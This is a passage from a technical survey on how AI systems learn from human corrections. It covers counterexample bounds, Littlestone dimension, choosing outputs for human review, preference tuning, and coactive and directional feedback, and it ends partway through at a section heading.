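*The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) proves that random counterexamples remove this problem for every finite class. Its algorithm proposes only hypotheses from the class and needs at most log₂ *N* proposals on average, about 16 for the expense rules. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) gives a simpler method that also handles more than two possible answers. The learner proposes the remaining hypothesis that agrees most often with the majority vote. With probability at least one half, the right answer to the counterexample differs from the majority's, so the correction rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses. Each correction therefore rules out at least a quarter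 of them on average. The resulting bound is weaker, about 38 corrections for the expense rules, but the algorithm needed fewer corrections than its bound in Bhatia's simulations.

Bhatia also shows that if a small error ε is acceptable, a learner can propose any hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. The expected number of corrections is then at most of order (1/ε) · log(*N*/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For an error of 1%, the factor 1/ε is 100, so choosing proposals carefully can save many corrections.

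### The Littlestone dimension

The number of hypotheses is often a poor guide to how many corrections a learner needs. For example, the halving algorithm identifies any of 1,000 possible single faults after one mistake. The Littlestone dimension, usually written *d*, is a more accurate guide.

It comes from a game in which a teacher presents cases one at a time and tries to make every answer wrong, while keeping at least one hypothesis consistent with all the teacher's corrections so far. For example, the cases might be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the hypotheses four cut-offs, from 1 to 4. Numbers at or above the cut-off are positive, so a cut-off of 4 makes every number negative. The teacher starts with 2. If the learner answers "positive", the teacher says "negative", which leaves cut-offs 3 and 4. If the learner answers "negative", the teacher says "positive", which leaves 1 and 2. Either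 way, one more number separates the two remaining cut-offs, so the teacher can contradict the learner again.

| Right answer for 2 | Next number | Right answer for it | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1 | positive | 1 |
| positive | 1 | negative | 2 |
| negative | 3 | positive | 3 |
| negative | 3 | negative | 4 |

The rows are the four paths through a mistake tree. Each branching point is a case, its two branches are different answers, and every path must fit at least one hypothesis. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree whose paths all have the same length. It is 2 here and 10 with 1,024 cut-offs, although the VC dimension is still 1. With cut-offs on a continuous line it is infinite, because the teacher can always find another number between the remaining cut-offs.

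For single faults, the Littlestone dimension is 1 however many components there are. Once the teacher says a particular component is faulty, only one hypothesis remains, so that branch can't go any deeper. The Littlestone dimension always lies between the VC dimension and log₂ *N*. For the expense rules, it is 10 or 11, since the VC dimension is at least 10 and the elimination algorithm never makes more than 11 mistakes.

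Littlestone proved that the best learner makes exactly *d* mistakes in the worst case. For each case, this learner works out the Littlestone dimension that would remain if each possible answer were correct, and chooses the answer that leaves the larger dimension. Each time it is wrong, the dimension falls by at least one. Halving can do slightly worse because it only counts hypotheses. In one of Littlestone's examples, with nine hypotheses, halving can make three mistakes, while the best learner makes at most two.

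These results apply when the learner may propose any rule. When the learner's proposals are restricted, *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) bounds their number by *c*ᵈ, where *c* is the smallest number such that the learner may propose any rule that, on every set of *c* cases, agrees with some hypothesis. For single faults among 1,000 components, *d* is 1 but *c* is 1,000, because the learner may not propose "nothing is faulty", which agrees with some hypothesis on any 999 components. The bound is therefore 1,000 proposals, and a hostile teacher can force the learner to make that many by correcting the first 999.

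### Why about *d* corrections are enough

Braverman and colleagues show that a learner can propose only hypotheses from its class and still need only about *d* corrections, as long as errors are reported symmetrically. This means that swapping the learner's hypothesis *h* with the true hypothesis *c* must not change the probability of any counterexample. These probabilities can still depend on the learner's previous proposals.

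Random counterexamples are symmetric, and so is a fixed order, such as always reporting the simplest case on which the two hypotheses disagree. The reviewer who checks only flagged components breaks the symmetry, because swapping the flagged component and the faulty one changes the report. Real complaints may break it too, because employees are likely to report claims that the system wrongly refused but have little reason to report those it wrongly paid.

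The proof depends on how a correction changes the Littlestone dimension of the version space, the set of remaining hypotheses. Suppose this dimension is *d*, and two hypotheses *h* and *c* give different answers for some case. One group of the remaining hypotheses agrees with *h* on that case, and another agrees with *c*. The two groups can't both have dimension *d*, because we could then put the case at the top of a new tree with a tree of depth *d* on each side, and the version space would have dimension *d* + 1.

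The case therefore lowers the dimension when *h* is the proposal and *c* is the truth, or the other way round, or both. Since symmetric reporting makes the case equally likely in both situations, the chances of no progress in the two situations add up to at most 1. If the target came from a known probability distribution, the learner could draw its proposal from the same distribution, and its chance of no progress would be at most one half. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the learner can do equally well without knowing the target's distribution if it draws its proposals from a suitable distribution of its own. Each drop in the dimension takes at most two rounds on average, so the expected number of proposals is at most 2*d* + 1, including the one that the teacher accepts.

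With some symmetric teachers, the learner needs a number of corrections proportional to *d*. Braverman and colleagues prove this using a mistake tree of depth *d*. They pick the target at random from the ends of the tree's paths, and the teacher returns the case where the learner's path and the target's path separate. The paths separate at the first case half the time, at the second a quarter of the time, and so on. On average, each correction therefore moves the learner at most two levels down the tree, so the learner needs at least *d*/2 rounds to reach the bottom.

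For the expense rules, where *d* is at most 11, a learner confined to its class needs at most 22 corrections on average if reporting is symmetric, whereas a hostile teacher could force at least 1,023. Even with symmetric reporting, a learner may need more than the average. But each round makes progress with probability at least one half, whatever happened before, so 30 corrections are enough with probability 95%. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, 2023) uses the same calculation for random counterexamples.

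These numbers are how many corrections a good learner would need, but a real system may not be able to learn this way. The learner has to know how the teacher picks counterexamples and, in each round, solve a game over all the remaining hypotheses, which is impractical when the class is large.

### The cost of saying only "wrong"

Users often reject an answer without supplying a better one, which researchers call bandit feedback. Rejecting one of *k* possible answers leaves *k* − 1, so a rejection reveals the correct answer only when there are two possible answers.

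Braverman and colleagues prove that with symmetric reporting, the expected number of rejections is at most of order

*d* · *k* · log *k*.

They also construct classes that need this many, up to a constant factor. Other classes may need far fewer, and nobody has yet found a formula that is accurate for every class.

For *d* = 5 and *k* = 100, the learner needs at most 10 corrections on average if users supply the right answers. If they only say "wrong", the estimate is *d* · *k* · ln *k*, or about 2,300, times an unknown constant. The published proof uses a constant of 120, which would put the upper bound at about 276,000 rejections.

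A simple class with the same *d* and *k* shows how much the number of corrections can vary. Suppose a system has to answer five unrelated questions, each with 100 equally likely answers. It needs at most five corrections if each one supplies the right answer. If corrections only reject wrong answers, the system has to try the possible answers one by one, which takes an average of 49.5 rejections per question, or about 250 in total, and never more than 495.

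The difficult classes need more corrections because their answers are linked. In Braverman and colleagues' construction, each hypothesis is a linear formula with several unknown coefficients, and the arithmetic wraps round at a prime number, as hours do on a clock. A random counterexample involves most of the coefficients at once, so learning that one answer is wrong rules out only about one in *k* of the remaining formulas. With 100⁵ hypotheses and 1% of those remaining ruled out each time, getting down to one takes about 2,300 rejections.

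These figures can help an overseer decide whether to write out the right answer. With the five unrelated questions, one correction replaces about 50 rejections. Writing the answer therefore saves time unless it takes more than 50 times as long as clicking "wrong", and it also leaves fewer outputs to read. If each question had ten possible answers instead of 100, the system would need only about 23 rejections for all five questions. Free text has so many possible answers that rejection alone may reveal very little, although people can also correct just part of an output.

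### When the estimates don't apply

All of these estimates require a finite number of hypotheses or a finite Littlestone dimension. Even a finite number can be too large for the estimate to be useful. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, so the halving bound is 16 billion corrections. The estimates are more helpful when corrections change something small, such as a set of rules the system follows.

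With infinitely many hypotheses, even a Littlestone dimension of 1 doesn't guarantee a limit on the expected number of corrections for a learner that must guess from within its class. Suppose the possible faulty components are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and reviewers come across high-numbered components less and less often. If the faulty one is far enough along the list, nearly every random counterexample will be the component the learner has just named, so no single limit holds for every target. Chase and colleagues show that if the target comes from a known probability distribution, the expected number of corrections is of order *d*, apart from logarithmic factors, because the learner can begin with the likelier hypotheses.

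The right rule must also be in the hypothesis class. Suppose the company accepts either a receipt or a manager's note, which no conjunction can express. The elimination algorithm drops the receipt requirement after wrongly refusing a claim with only a note, and drops the note requirement after wrongly refusing one with only a receipt. It then pays claims with neither, and it can't add a requirement back. More corrections of the same kind won't help, because the system needs a different hypothesis class.

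A single false correction can do similar damage. If the true cut-off is 0.3 and a reviewer says that 0.6 is negative, the learner rules out every cut-off up to 0.6, including the right one. Later corrections can't restore it and may eventually rule out every remaining hypothesis. A change of policy has the same effect if it makes earlier corrections wrong. The results of Braverman and colleagues still hold if the target changes during learning, but only if the new target fits all the feedback so far.

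Language models may also fail to follow the corrections they have received. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested models on regular expressions, short patterns that describe sets of text strings. A program compared each proposed expression with the target and returned strings on which they differed. On the hardest tasks in two sets, success rose from 3.2% with ordinary prompting to 38.1% with these counterexamples in one set, and from 38.9% to 74.1% in the other.

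Besides adding counterexamples, the system prompted the model to explain what had gone wrong and checked each proposal against all the earlier counterexamples before submitting it. The check was useful because models sometimes proposed expressions that contradicted feedback they had already received. A learner that does this may need the same correction more than once, which the bounds don't allow for. Developers can catch this by testing each new version on every case that people have already corrected.

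## Choosing which outputs a person should review

An overseer who can read only 300 of a system's 20,000 weekly outputs needs a rule for choosing which 300. The overseer decides separately what to fix in each one.

### Random review and uncertainty sampling

The simplest rule gives each of *N* outputs the same chance of review, *n*/*N*, which here is 1.5%. If 2% of the outputs are wrong, 300 random reviews turn up six errors on average. Six is few for ten hours of reading, but the reviews also give an estimate of the whole week's error rate, accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points. Random review fails when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 20 of the week's outputs are wrong, and there is a 74% chance that the 300 include none of them.

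Uncertainty sampling sends the reviewer the outputs that the system is least sure about. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the system gives to its preferred answer and *p*₂ the probability it gives to its second choice. There are three common measures:

| Measure | Formula | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − *p*₁ | highest |
| Margin | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | lowest |
| Entropy | −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ | highest |

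Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out the probabilities are. With only two possible answers, least confidence, margin and entropy all rank the outputs in the same order, but with more answers the order can differ. Suppose an expenses system can pay a claim, refuse it or refer it to a manager. It gives these options probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one claim, and 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 for another. A person would review the first claim if outputs were chosen by margin, but the second if they were chosen by least confidence or entropy.

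Uncertainty sampling can waste reviews on cases that are inherently unclear. For example, the system will remain uncertain about a claim with an illegible receipt however much it learns. The method also depends on the system's probabilities being roughly right.

### Disagreement and information gain

Another approach is to ask several models and review the cases on which they disagree most. This is called query by committee. If each of *m* models answers +1 for yes or −1 for no, the rule picks the case *x* with the smallest value of

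|*h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*ₘ(*x*)| / *m*.

*Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz) applies this rule to Simon, a robot that learns to recognize arrangements of coloured paper shapes. The committee is the version space, the set of hypotheses that fit every label so far. In a simplified example, the target is "red" and the teacher first shows a small red circle. Seven hypotheses fit, from "red" alone to "small red circle". A small green circle splits them three to four, and the teacher's "no" leaves four. A large red circle then splits those two to two, and a small red square separates the last pair.

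Disagreement fails when the whole committee makes the same mistake. Models that have learned from much the same data may well do so.

Expected information gain measures how much a review should reduce the uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. If *H* stands for entropy, the gain from reviewing a case is

*H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each hypothesis's prediction),

where both averages give likelier hypotheses more weight. For the illegible receipt, every hypothesis might put the chance of payment at 50%. The average prediction then has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each separate prediction, so the gain is zero. For a claim with a manager's note instead of a receipt, half the hypotheses might say "certainly pay" and half "certainly refuse". The average prediction is again 50%, but this time the gain is a full bit. Uncertainty sampling can't tell these two claims apart.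 When every hypothesis gives a definite answer, information gain and disagreement choose the same cases.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a related method for collecting human preferences. It is based on D-optimal design, which picks the comparisons that should most shrink the range of plausible model weights, and it also allows for differences in expertise between labellers.

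Calculating the gain exactly means working through every hypothesis, so people have to approximate it for a large model. The gain also depends on which hypotheses the system is considering. If they are all wrong about a case in the same way, the formula gives that case a gain of zero.

### Errors the system makes with confidence

Suppose the expenses system treats a manager's note as a receipt, with 99% confidence, and 2% of claims have only a note. Uncertainty sampling would rank these claims near the bottom of the list. Other models with the same training would probably agree with the system, and the calculated information gain would be close to zero. The overseer could spend all 300 weekly reviews on unclear claims and never open any of the 400 claims the system gets wrong.

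The usual remedy is to choose some of the outputs for review at random. If 60 of the 300 reviews are random, the overseer has a 70% chance of seeing at least one of these errors in a week. With 150 random reviews, the chance is 95%.

Some errors are hard to find however the questions are chosen. In 2006, Sanjoy Dasgupta gave the example of a rule that is either right everywhere or wrong in one small slice of cases, with no clue to which slice. If there are 100 possible slices, each containing 1% of cases, a learner has to ask about roughly half of them for an even chance of finding the faulty one. Choosing the questions works no better than asking at random. But a person who knows that the mileage rules changed last week can check the mileage claims first.

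### The probability that a reviewer would edit an output

Records of past reviews can reveal errors in outputs that the system was confident about. Mirrokni and colleagues base their selection rule on the edit probability, the chance that a reviewer who opened an output would change it. They look for the rule that leaves the lowest share of errors among skipped outputs while keeping reviewing costs within a budget and the share of reviews that end in a confirmation at or below a limit, ε.

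They prove that the best rule is to review an output when

edit probability > *a* + *b* × cost,

where *a* and *b* are the same for every output. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.02 per minute. An output that takes 5 minutes to check needs an edit probability above 0.2, while one that takes 30 minutes needs a probability above 0.7.

The value of *b* reflects how scarce the reviewer's time is, and it is zero if the budget covers everything else the rule would select. The value of *a* depends on the limit on confirmations, but the proof shows that it is above zero even if that limit has no effect. In that case, *a* equals the share of errors among the skipped outputs, because the goal is to minimize that share rather than the number of errors. For example, if the overseer skips 100 outputs with 10 expected errors, reviewing one with a 5% chance of error leaves 99 outputs with 9.95 expected errors,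 which raises the error rate from 10% to about 10.05%. An overseer who cares about the number of errors that get through should set *a* lower.

The rule also treats all errors as equally harmful. With the values above, an output that takes 45 minutes to check would need an edit probability above 1, so nobody would ever review it, which would be a bad policy if the longest outputs were contracts. If the limit on confirmations has no effect, the same proof works with expected harm in place of edit probability, and a long contract with a small chance of an expensive error could then qualify for review.

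### Learning from reviewed outputs only

In practice, nobody knows the edit probabilities in advance, and only reviewed outputs reveal whether they needed an edit. Mirrokni and colleagues' algorithm, EDIT, therefore estimates the probabilities as it goes along. It handles outputs in batches:

1. A small model gives each output a score between 0 and 1 as an estimate of its edit probability.
2. The algorithm sets *b* to the smallest value that keeps the batch within budget, then sends the reviewer every output whose score is above *a* + *b* × cost.
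3. The reviewer confirms or edits each of these outputs, and the algorithm adds γ × (share confirmed − ε) to *a*, without letting it fall below zero.
4. The small model updates its scores using the reviewer's decisions.

The constant γ controls how quickly *a* changes. If γ is 0.1, ε is 0.5 and the reviewer confirms four outputs out of five, *a* rises by 0.03 and the next selection is a little stricter.

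After *T* batches, the average share of confirmations is at most ε + (1 + γ)/(γ*T*). With 250 batches and a γ of 0.1, the second term is 0.044. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outputs, even if their mix changes over time, because *a* can't rise far above 1. No score can exceed 1, so reviews stop once *a* does.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It holds even if the scores are random, and it puts no limit on the number of missed errors. A batch with no reviews counts as having no confirmations, so an algorithm that reviewed almost nothing would also meet the guarantee.

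EDIT can also get stuck if the small model starts out giving manager's-note claims low scores, because nobody reviews those claims and the model never receives the evidence that would raise their scores. The algorithm never tries low-scoring outputs at random, so an overseer who uses it should add a step that does. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in deciding when to pay for an expert's answer. Poor early results can make an expert look not worth the fee, and once the queries stop, the learner has no new answers to help it learn how to use that expert. The paper's algorithm gives a bonus to experts whose value is still uncertain.

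### Results on four benchmarks

Mirrokni and colleagues tested EDIT on answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, to questions from four benchmarks. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro contains ten-option questions from many subjects, PopQA contains questions about facts that are often obscure, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. Answers arrived in 250 batches of ten, with at most five reviews allowed per batch.

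The benchmarks' answer keys replaced a human reviewer, so an answer counted as needing an edit if it didn't match the key. As a check, a person judged 200 of the answers and agreed with the key on 96.5% of them.

The table compares EDIT using a learned score, EDIT using Llama's estimate of how likely an editor is to change its answer, and Llama picking answers directly from each batch. The share of answers reviewed is calculated from the paper's reported recall, missed edits and precision.

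| Benchmark | Answers needing an edit | Learned score | Llama's own estimates | Llama picks directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 26% | reviewed 44%, found 78% of errors | reviewed 39%, found 69% | reviewed 38%, found 62% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47% | reviewed 50%, found 70% | reviewed 29%, found 29% | reviewed 24%, found 24% |
| PopQA | 56% | reviewed 31%, found 41% | reviewed 21%, found 28% | reviewed 17%, found 22% |
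| GPQA | 46% | reviewed 50%, found 64% | reviewed 49%, found 62% | reviewed 31%, found 31% |

Reviewing a random share of the answers finds, on average, the same share of the errors. On MMLU-Pro, choosing answers using Llama's own estimates worked no better than choosing at random, since 47% of the chosen answers needed an edit, the same as in the whole set. The learned score did better than random choice on all four benchmarks with a text encoder less than a thousandth the size of Llama, and larger encoders improved the results further.

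Repeating the test with Qwen3-32B gave a different result. The model's own estimates found 94% of its mathematics errors by selecting 47% of the answers, while the learned score found 81% by selecting 45%. Overseers should therefore check a model's estimates against a random sample from their own task before relying on the estimates.

The test favored the learned score. The researchers drew the batches with replacement from a fixed pool, so each of the 500 mathematics problems came up about five times, and the score could benefit when the same answer had appeared before. The budget also covered up to half of all answers, and at least a quarter were wrong. The task is much harder for an overseer who can read 1.5% of outputs when 2% of all outputs are wrong.

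### Finding errors and teaching the most

A system can sometimes learn more from a review of an output that is less likely to be wrong. Suppose a learner's cut-off is 0.6 and the true one is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Its answer at 0.59 has a 97.5% chance of being wrong, but correcting it rules out only the cut-offs between 0.59 and 0.6. Its answer at 0.4 has a 50% chance of being wrong, and either verdict halves the range. Reviewing the answer at 0.4 yields 1 bit of information on average, compared with 0.17 bits at 0.59. EDIT would count the review at 0.4 as unnecessary if it confirmed the answer, even though a confirmation there is as informative as a correction.

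The same thing happens when errors come in groups. If the expenses system wrongly refuses 40 claims in foreign currencies for the same reason, all 40 may have a high edit probability. The claimants still need their money, so someone should fix all 40 decisions, but the system may need only one or two of those corrections to learn from. EDIT can make the repetition worse, because each edit raises the scores of similar outputs, so the next batch may contain more of them.

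An overseer who wants to improve the system should therefore choose outputs that are likely to contain errors and that differ from one another. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents an algorithm that selects training data for both usefulness and diversity, with a mathematical guarantee on the quality of the selection. A simpler method is to group similar outputs and review one or two from each group. Mirrokni and colleagues measured only how many errors their method found, not whether training on the corrections would improve the model.

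### What selection saves when tuning language models

Developers often tune a language model by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these choices to make the preferred answers more likely. Since each comparison takes a person's time, researchers have tried to select the most informative ones.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests one such method against random selection with the same number of comparisons. The method finds prompts on which the model is uncertain, then filters pairs of answers by the gap between their estimated rewards. The paper concludes that random selection is hard to beat. Modern language models already know a great deal before tuning, and when the model being tuned writes the answers for people to compare, even a random set contains many relevant examples, so selection adds little. A team planning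 to collect preferences shouldn't count on a selection method to reduce the number of comparisons it needs until the method has beaten random selection in a trial on the team's own task.

Selection may also help by keeping harmful examples out. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that language models learn quickly during tuning and that too much data can make them worse, by causing overfitting or exposing them to harmful content. It proposes criteria for finding informative comparisons and for filtering out problematic ones.

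Google Research (2025) describes a much larger saving, a 10,000-fold cut in training data. A blog post by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, explains the steps. A language model first labels a large pool of examples. The developers then use clustering to find where examples labelled positive and negative overlap, and experts label these confusing cases. The developers retrain the model and repeat the process, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, to track how closely the model matches the experts.

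The experiment compared about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers with 250 to 450 labels from experts, collected over five or six rounds. That is 220 to 400 times fewer labels, so the 10,000-fold figure must come from another comparison. More importantly, the smaller set was both labelled by experts and chosen by an algorithm. Without a third group of 450 randomly chosen cases with expert labels, the experiment can't show how much of the saving came from selection. It does suggest that a few hundred careful labels can replace a very large number of less careful ones.

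### Sharing the choice between teacher and learner

A learner can identify which cases would resolve its uncertainty, but a teacher may know about problems that the learner has no evidence of. *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) proposes that the teacher pick some cases and the learner ask about others.

One example is a conjunction, like the rule for paying expense claims, with six yes/no features. A learner that chooses every case itself needs between 10 and 64 questions at worst, because it may search for a long time before it finds a case that meets all the requirements. If the teacher first shows it one such case, six questions are enough, because the learner can change one feature at a time and ask whether the result still meets the requirements.

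The teacher can further reduce the number of questions by giving a second positive example that changes every irrelevant feature at once. The learner can't safely do this itself, because if it changes several features and the answer is no, it can't tell which one mattered. In the expenses example, with ten features, the learner would need ten questions after the first payable claim but only three after the second. The teacher and learner together use five labelled examples, the same number as in the smallest teaching set, and the teacher chooses only two of them.

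Cakmak and Thomaz asked four groups of ten people to teach a virtual agent the concept "house", defined as a pink triangle on top of a square. People in the mixed-initiative group learned how to choose the first two examples, then pressed an "Any questions?" button until the agent had no more questions. Everyone in this group taught the concept completely, with the fewest possible examples or close to it. Their examples were significantly more informative than those of the other groups, including one that had the button but no advice on how to begin.

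The study used a type of rule that divides neatly between teacher and learner, and it leaves open whether other types do. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who got no advice on choosing examples taught no faster with shared initiative than when the learner asked everything. They still preferred shared initiative because they found constant questions annoying. A learner that works with people for long periods also needs some limit on how often it asks.

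The teacher has to understand the questions, too. In a pilot study by Chao and colleagues, the robot Simon asked about a shape by pointing, looking at a group of shapes and lighting up its ears in the colour it needed. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures misread them in various ways (red ears could be taken as anger, for instance). They generally understood that Simon needed more examples, but not which kind. These five took 32 minutes on average, and Simon's accuracy was 71%. The two who understood the gestures took 20 minutes and reached 94%. Another two people, who taught a version of Simon that asked no questions, took 25 minutes and reached 80%. The groups are too small for firm conclusions.

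Both people who understood the questions wanted more control over the lesson. One of them followed every suggestion and taught all four concepts perfectly, but became sceptical when Simon stopped asking questions, and so tested it repeatedly. The two who received no questions wished Simon could ask some, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

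## Choosing which error to correct and in what form

An overseer who finds several mistakes in an output may have time to fix only one. Dasgupta and Luby use the cut-off on a line to show how much the choice of which to fix matters. Their learner displays *c* numbers with the labels it has given them, and an expert either accepts the display or corrects one wrong label.

### Which of several errors to fix

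Suppose the true cut-off is 0, so every number should have the label 1. The learner's cut-off is 1, so it labels everything 0. It shows the expert four random numbers, all with the wrong label. Whichever number the expert corrects becomes the new cut-off, because this learner keeps its cut-off as high as the feedback allows.

Four random numbers divide the line into five gaps that average 0.2 in length, so the lowest number is 0.2 on average and the highest is 0.8. If the expert fixes the most glaring error, the one furthest from the true cut-off, the new cut-off averages 0.8. Fixing the least obvious error lowers that average to 0.2, and labeling a single random number lowers it to 0.5. An expert who looks at four answers and fixes the worst one therefore teaches less than one who labels a single number at random.

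The same comparison works for any current cut-off *v*:

| What the expert labels | Expected new cut-off | *v* = 1, *c* = 4 | *v* = 0.1, *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most glaring error | *v* − [1 − (1 − *v*)ᶜ(1 + *cv*)]/(*c* + 1) | 0.8 | 0.084 |
| One random number | *v* − *v*²/2 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| The least obvious error | [1 − (1 − *v*)ᶜ⁺¹]/(*c* + 1) | 0.2 | 0.082 |

Each formula is the integral, from *u* = 0 to *u* = *v*, of the probability that the new cut-off is above *u*. If the expert fixes the least obvious error, the new cut-off is above *u* only when all *c* numbers are, which has probability (1 − *u*)ᶜ. If the expert fixes the most glaring error, the new cut-off is above *u* when at least one number falls between *u* and *v*, or when no number falls below *v*, so there is nothing to correct. That probability is 1 − (1 − *v* + *u*)ᶜ + (1 − *v*)ᶜ.

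The choice of which error to correct matters most while the learner is still inaccurate. Once its cut-off is down to 0.1, a display of four numbers rarely contains more than one error, so both experts usually make the same correction. A correction from either expert then lowers the cut-off more than three times as much as a random label would.

Dasgupta and Luby note that people tend to fix the biggest mistake. Suppose an expenses system refuses meal claims of £12, £30 and £48, although the company pays up to £50. Refusing £12 looks like the biggest mistake, but correcting the £48 refusal also shows that the two smaller claims should be paid. The biggest mistake can still be the better one to correct when smaller ones depend on it. In a family tree of species, for example, some minor mistakes may disappear once a biologist has fixed a major one. The most informative correction is the one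 that changes the most other answers. An error that would cause harm needs fixing even if the correction changes no other answers.

An expert who always picks the least helpful error can delay the learner for only a limited number of rounds. The proof of the earlier guarantee, which is of order (*c*/ε) · log(|*H*|/δ), gives an explicit limit of 2*c*(2ℓ/ε + 1) rounds, where ℓ is the natural logarithm of |*H*|/δ. For the 59,049 expense rules, with four claims per display, 1% of displays faulty and 95% confidence, the limit is about 22,400 displays. If the claims in a display are independent, 1% of displays faulty means only about 0.25% of claims are wrong. Reaching that accuracy by labelling one random claim per round would take a number of rounds of the same order.

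Some tasks do need on the order of *c*/ε rounds. Suppose each display has 20 numbers. In 98% of rounds they all lie in the upper half of the line, and in the other 2% they are 1/40, 2/40, …, 20/40. An expert who always fixes the most glaring error corrects the low display one number at a time, from the highest down. The learner has to see that display at least ten times before its overall error rate falls to 1%, which takes about 500 rounds on average. If the expert corrected the lowest number first, the learner would need to see the display only once, which takes about 50 rounds on average.

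Few developers can retrain a system after every correction. Dasgupta and Luby show that a learner can keep each version for a fixed number of rounds, even after feedback has contradicted it. The learner then needs at most 8*c*ℓ/ε rounds and 4*c* versions. In the expenses example, this means up to 16 versions, each used for about 2,800 displays. Updating in batches doubles the limit on the number of displays.

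### When a slight improvement is enough

The expert in these examples knows the right label, but an overseer reading a summary or watching a robot can often see how to improve the result without knowing the best one. Shivaswamy and Joachims designed coactive learning for this situation in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012).

The learner describes each possible output *y* for a situation *x* by a list of features, φ(*x*, *y*). It multiplies them by its weights **w** and proposes the output with the highest total. The person has weights of their own, **w**\*, which they may not be able to state. They return an output *ȳ* that is better by their own weights, and the learner updates:

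**w** ← **w** + φ(*x*, *ȳ*) − φ(*x*, *y*).

If the learner's summary has 300 words and one example, and the person changes it to 200 words and two examples, the learner lowers its weight on length and raises its weight on examples. This update rule is called the preference perceptron.

The guarantee depends on how much the person improves each output. Suppose every improvement closes at least a share α of the gap in value between the learner's output and the best one. The learner's regret is the average size of that gap over *T* rounds. If no feature list is longer than *R* (as a vector), the regret is at most

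2*R*‖**w**\*‖/(α√*T*).

In the proof, the weights start at zero, so they end up as the sum of all the changes in features. The total improvement by the person's standards is therefore **w** · **w**\*, which is at most ‖**w**‖‖**w**\*‖. The weights grow slowly because the learner's own proposal had the highest score under **w**, so no update has a positive component along **w**, and each update has length at most 2*R*. After *T* rounds, ‖**w**‖ is at most 2*R*√*T*, so the total improvement is at most 2*R*‖**w**\*‖√*T* and the total gap is at most 1/α times that. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) treats coactive learning as a special case of a more general method for robots, whose total regret also grows as √*T*.

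The learner doesn't need to know α. If some of the person's changes fall short of a share α, or even make the output worse, the bound gains an extra term for the shortfall.

Halving α doubles the bound, and bringing the bound back down takes four times as many rounds. By this worst-case measure, an edit that closes half the gap is worthwhile only if reading and editing together take less than a quarter of the time a complete fix would. Slight improvements are enough for the system to learn, but they may take more of the person's time in total than complete fixes.

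### A direction without a size

Even a slight improvement can be hard to give, because a person who changes too much may make the output worse. The room for error shrinks as the learner gets better. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simulated pendulum. With a coactive-style update, the system learned quickly from corrections of size 0.00125, but they pushed it off course once it was close to the desired motion. Corrections of size 0.0008 avoided this problem, but the system learned slowly.

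The alternative asks the person only for a direction, such as "left" or "up". The robot plans the motion that minimizes an objective, which is a weighted sum of features with *r* unknown weights. If the person says "left", a small move to the left must lower the objective under the true weights. This condition is a linear inequality, so it cuts the space of possible weights in two along a flat surface, and the robot discards the side that violates it. The cut always passes through the robot's current guess, because the planned motion is the best one under that guess.

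The method is known as a cutting-plane method. Its speed depends on where the guess lies, since a cut near the edge of the remaining region might remove very little. The robot therefore places its guess at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. Each correction then removes at least 1/*r* of the volume, whichever valid direction the person gives. If no weight is larger than *R* at the start, the region is no bigger than a cube with sides of 2ε after at most

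*r* · ln(*R*/ε)/(−ln(1 − 1/*r*))

corrections. With four weights, an *R* of 5 and an ε of 0.1, the limit is 55. With ten weights it is 372, so this method suits preferences that depend on only a few features.

People needed far fewer corrections in practice, because the robot's motion becomes acceptable well before its weights are exact. Jin and colleagues asked 17 volunteers from an engineering college to play two simulated games, steering a robot arm round an obstacle and guiding a drone through a gate. The robot had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with the paper's method and five with a comparison method, in which the length of a key press set the size of the correction.

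| | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Robot arm: success rate | 98% | 80% |
| Drone: corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |
| Drone: success rate | 94% | 82% |

One participant's drone round shows how the cuts work. The weight on height started at 0 and could range from −8 to 8, with negative values favouring higher flight. The participant pressed "up" twice, which moved the weight to about −4. The drone then flew too high, so the participant pressed "down", and the weight rose to about −1.9. The overshoot did no harm because each press gave the right direction for the motion the participant was then watching.

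The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from asking only for directions, because the two methods also learned differently. One cut away half-spaces, while the other moved its weights by small fixed steps. Timing a key press is also an awkward way to indicate size, and a person guiding a real arm by hand might judge size better.

Jin and colleagues point out another weakness of coactive learning. A learner can have low regret, meaning that its outputs are nearly as good as the best ones, with the wrong weights. In two of their three pendulum tests, the coactive update settled on the wrong weights even though the motion was right. Such a learner might go wrong in a new situation where the difference between its weights and the right ones matters.

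### What a push leaves unclear

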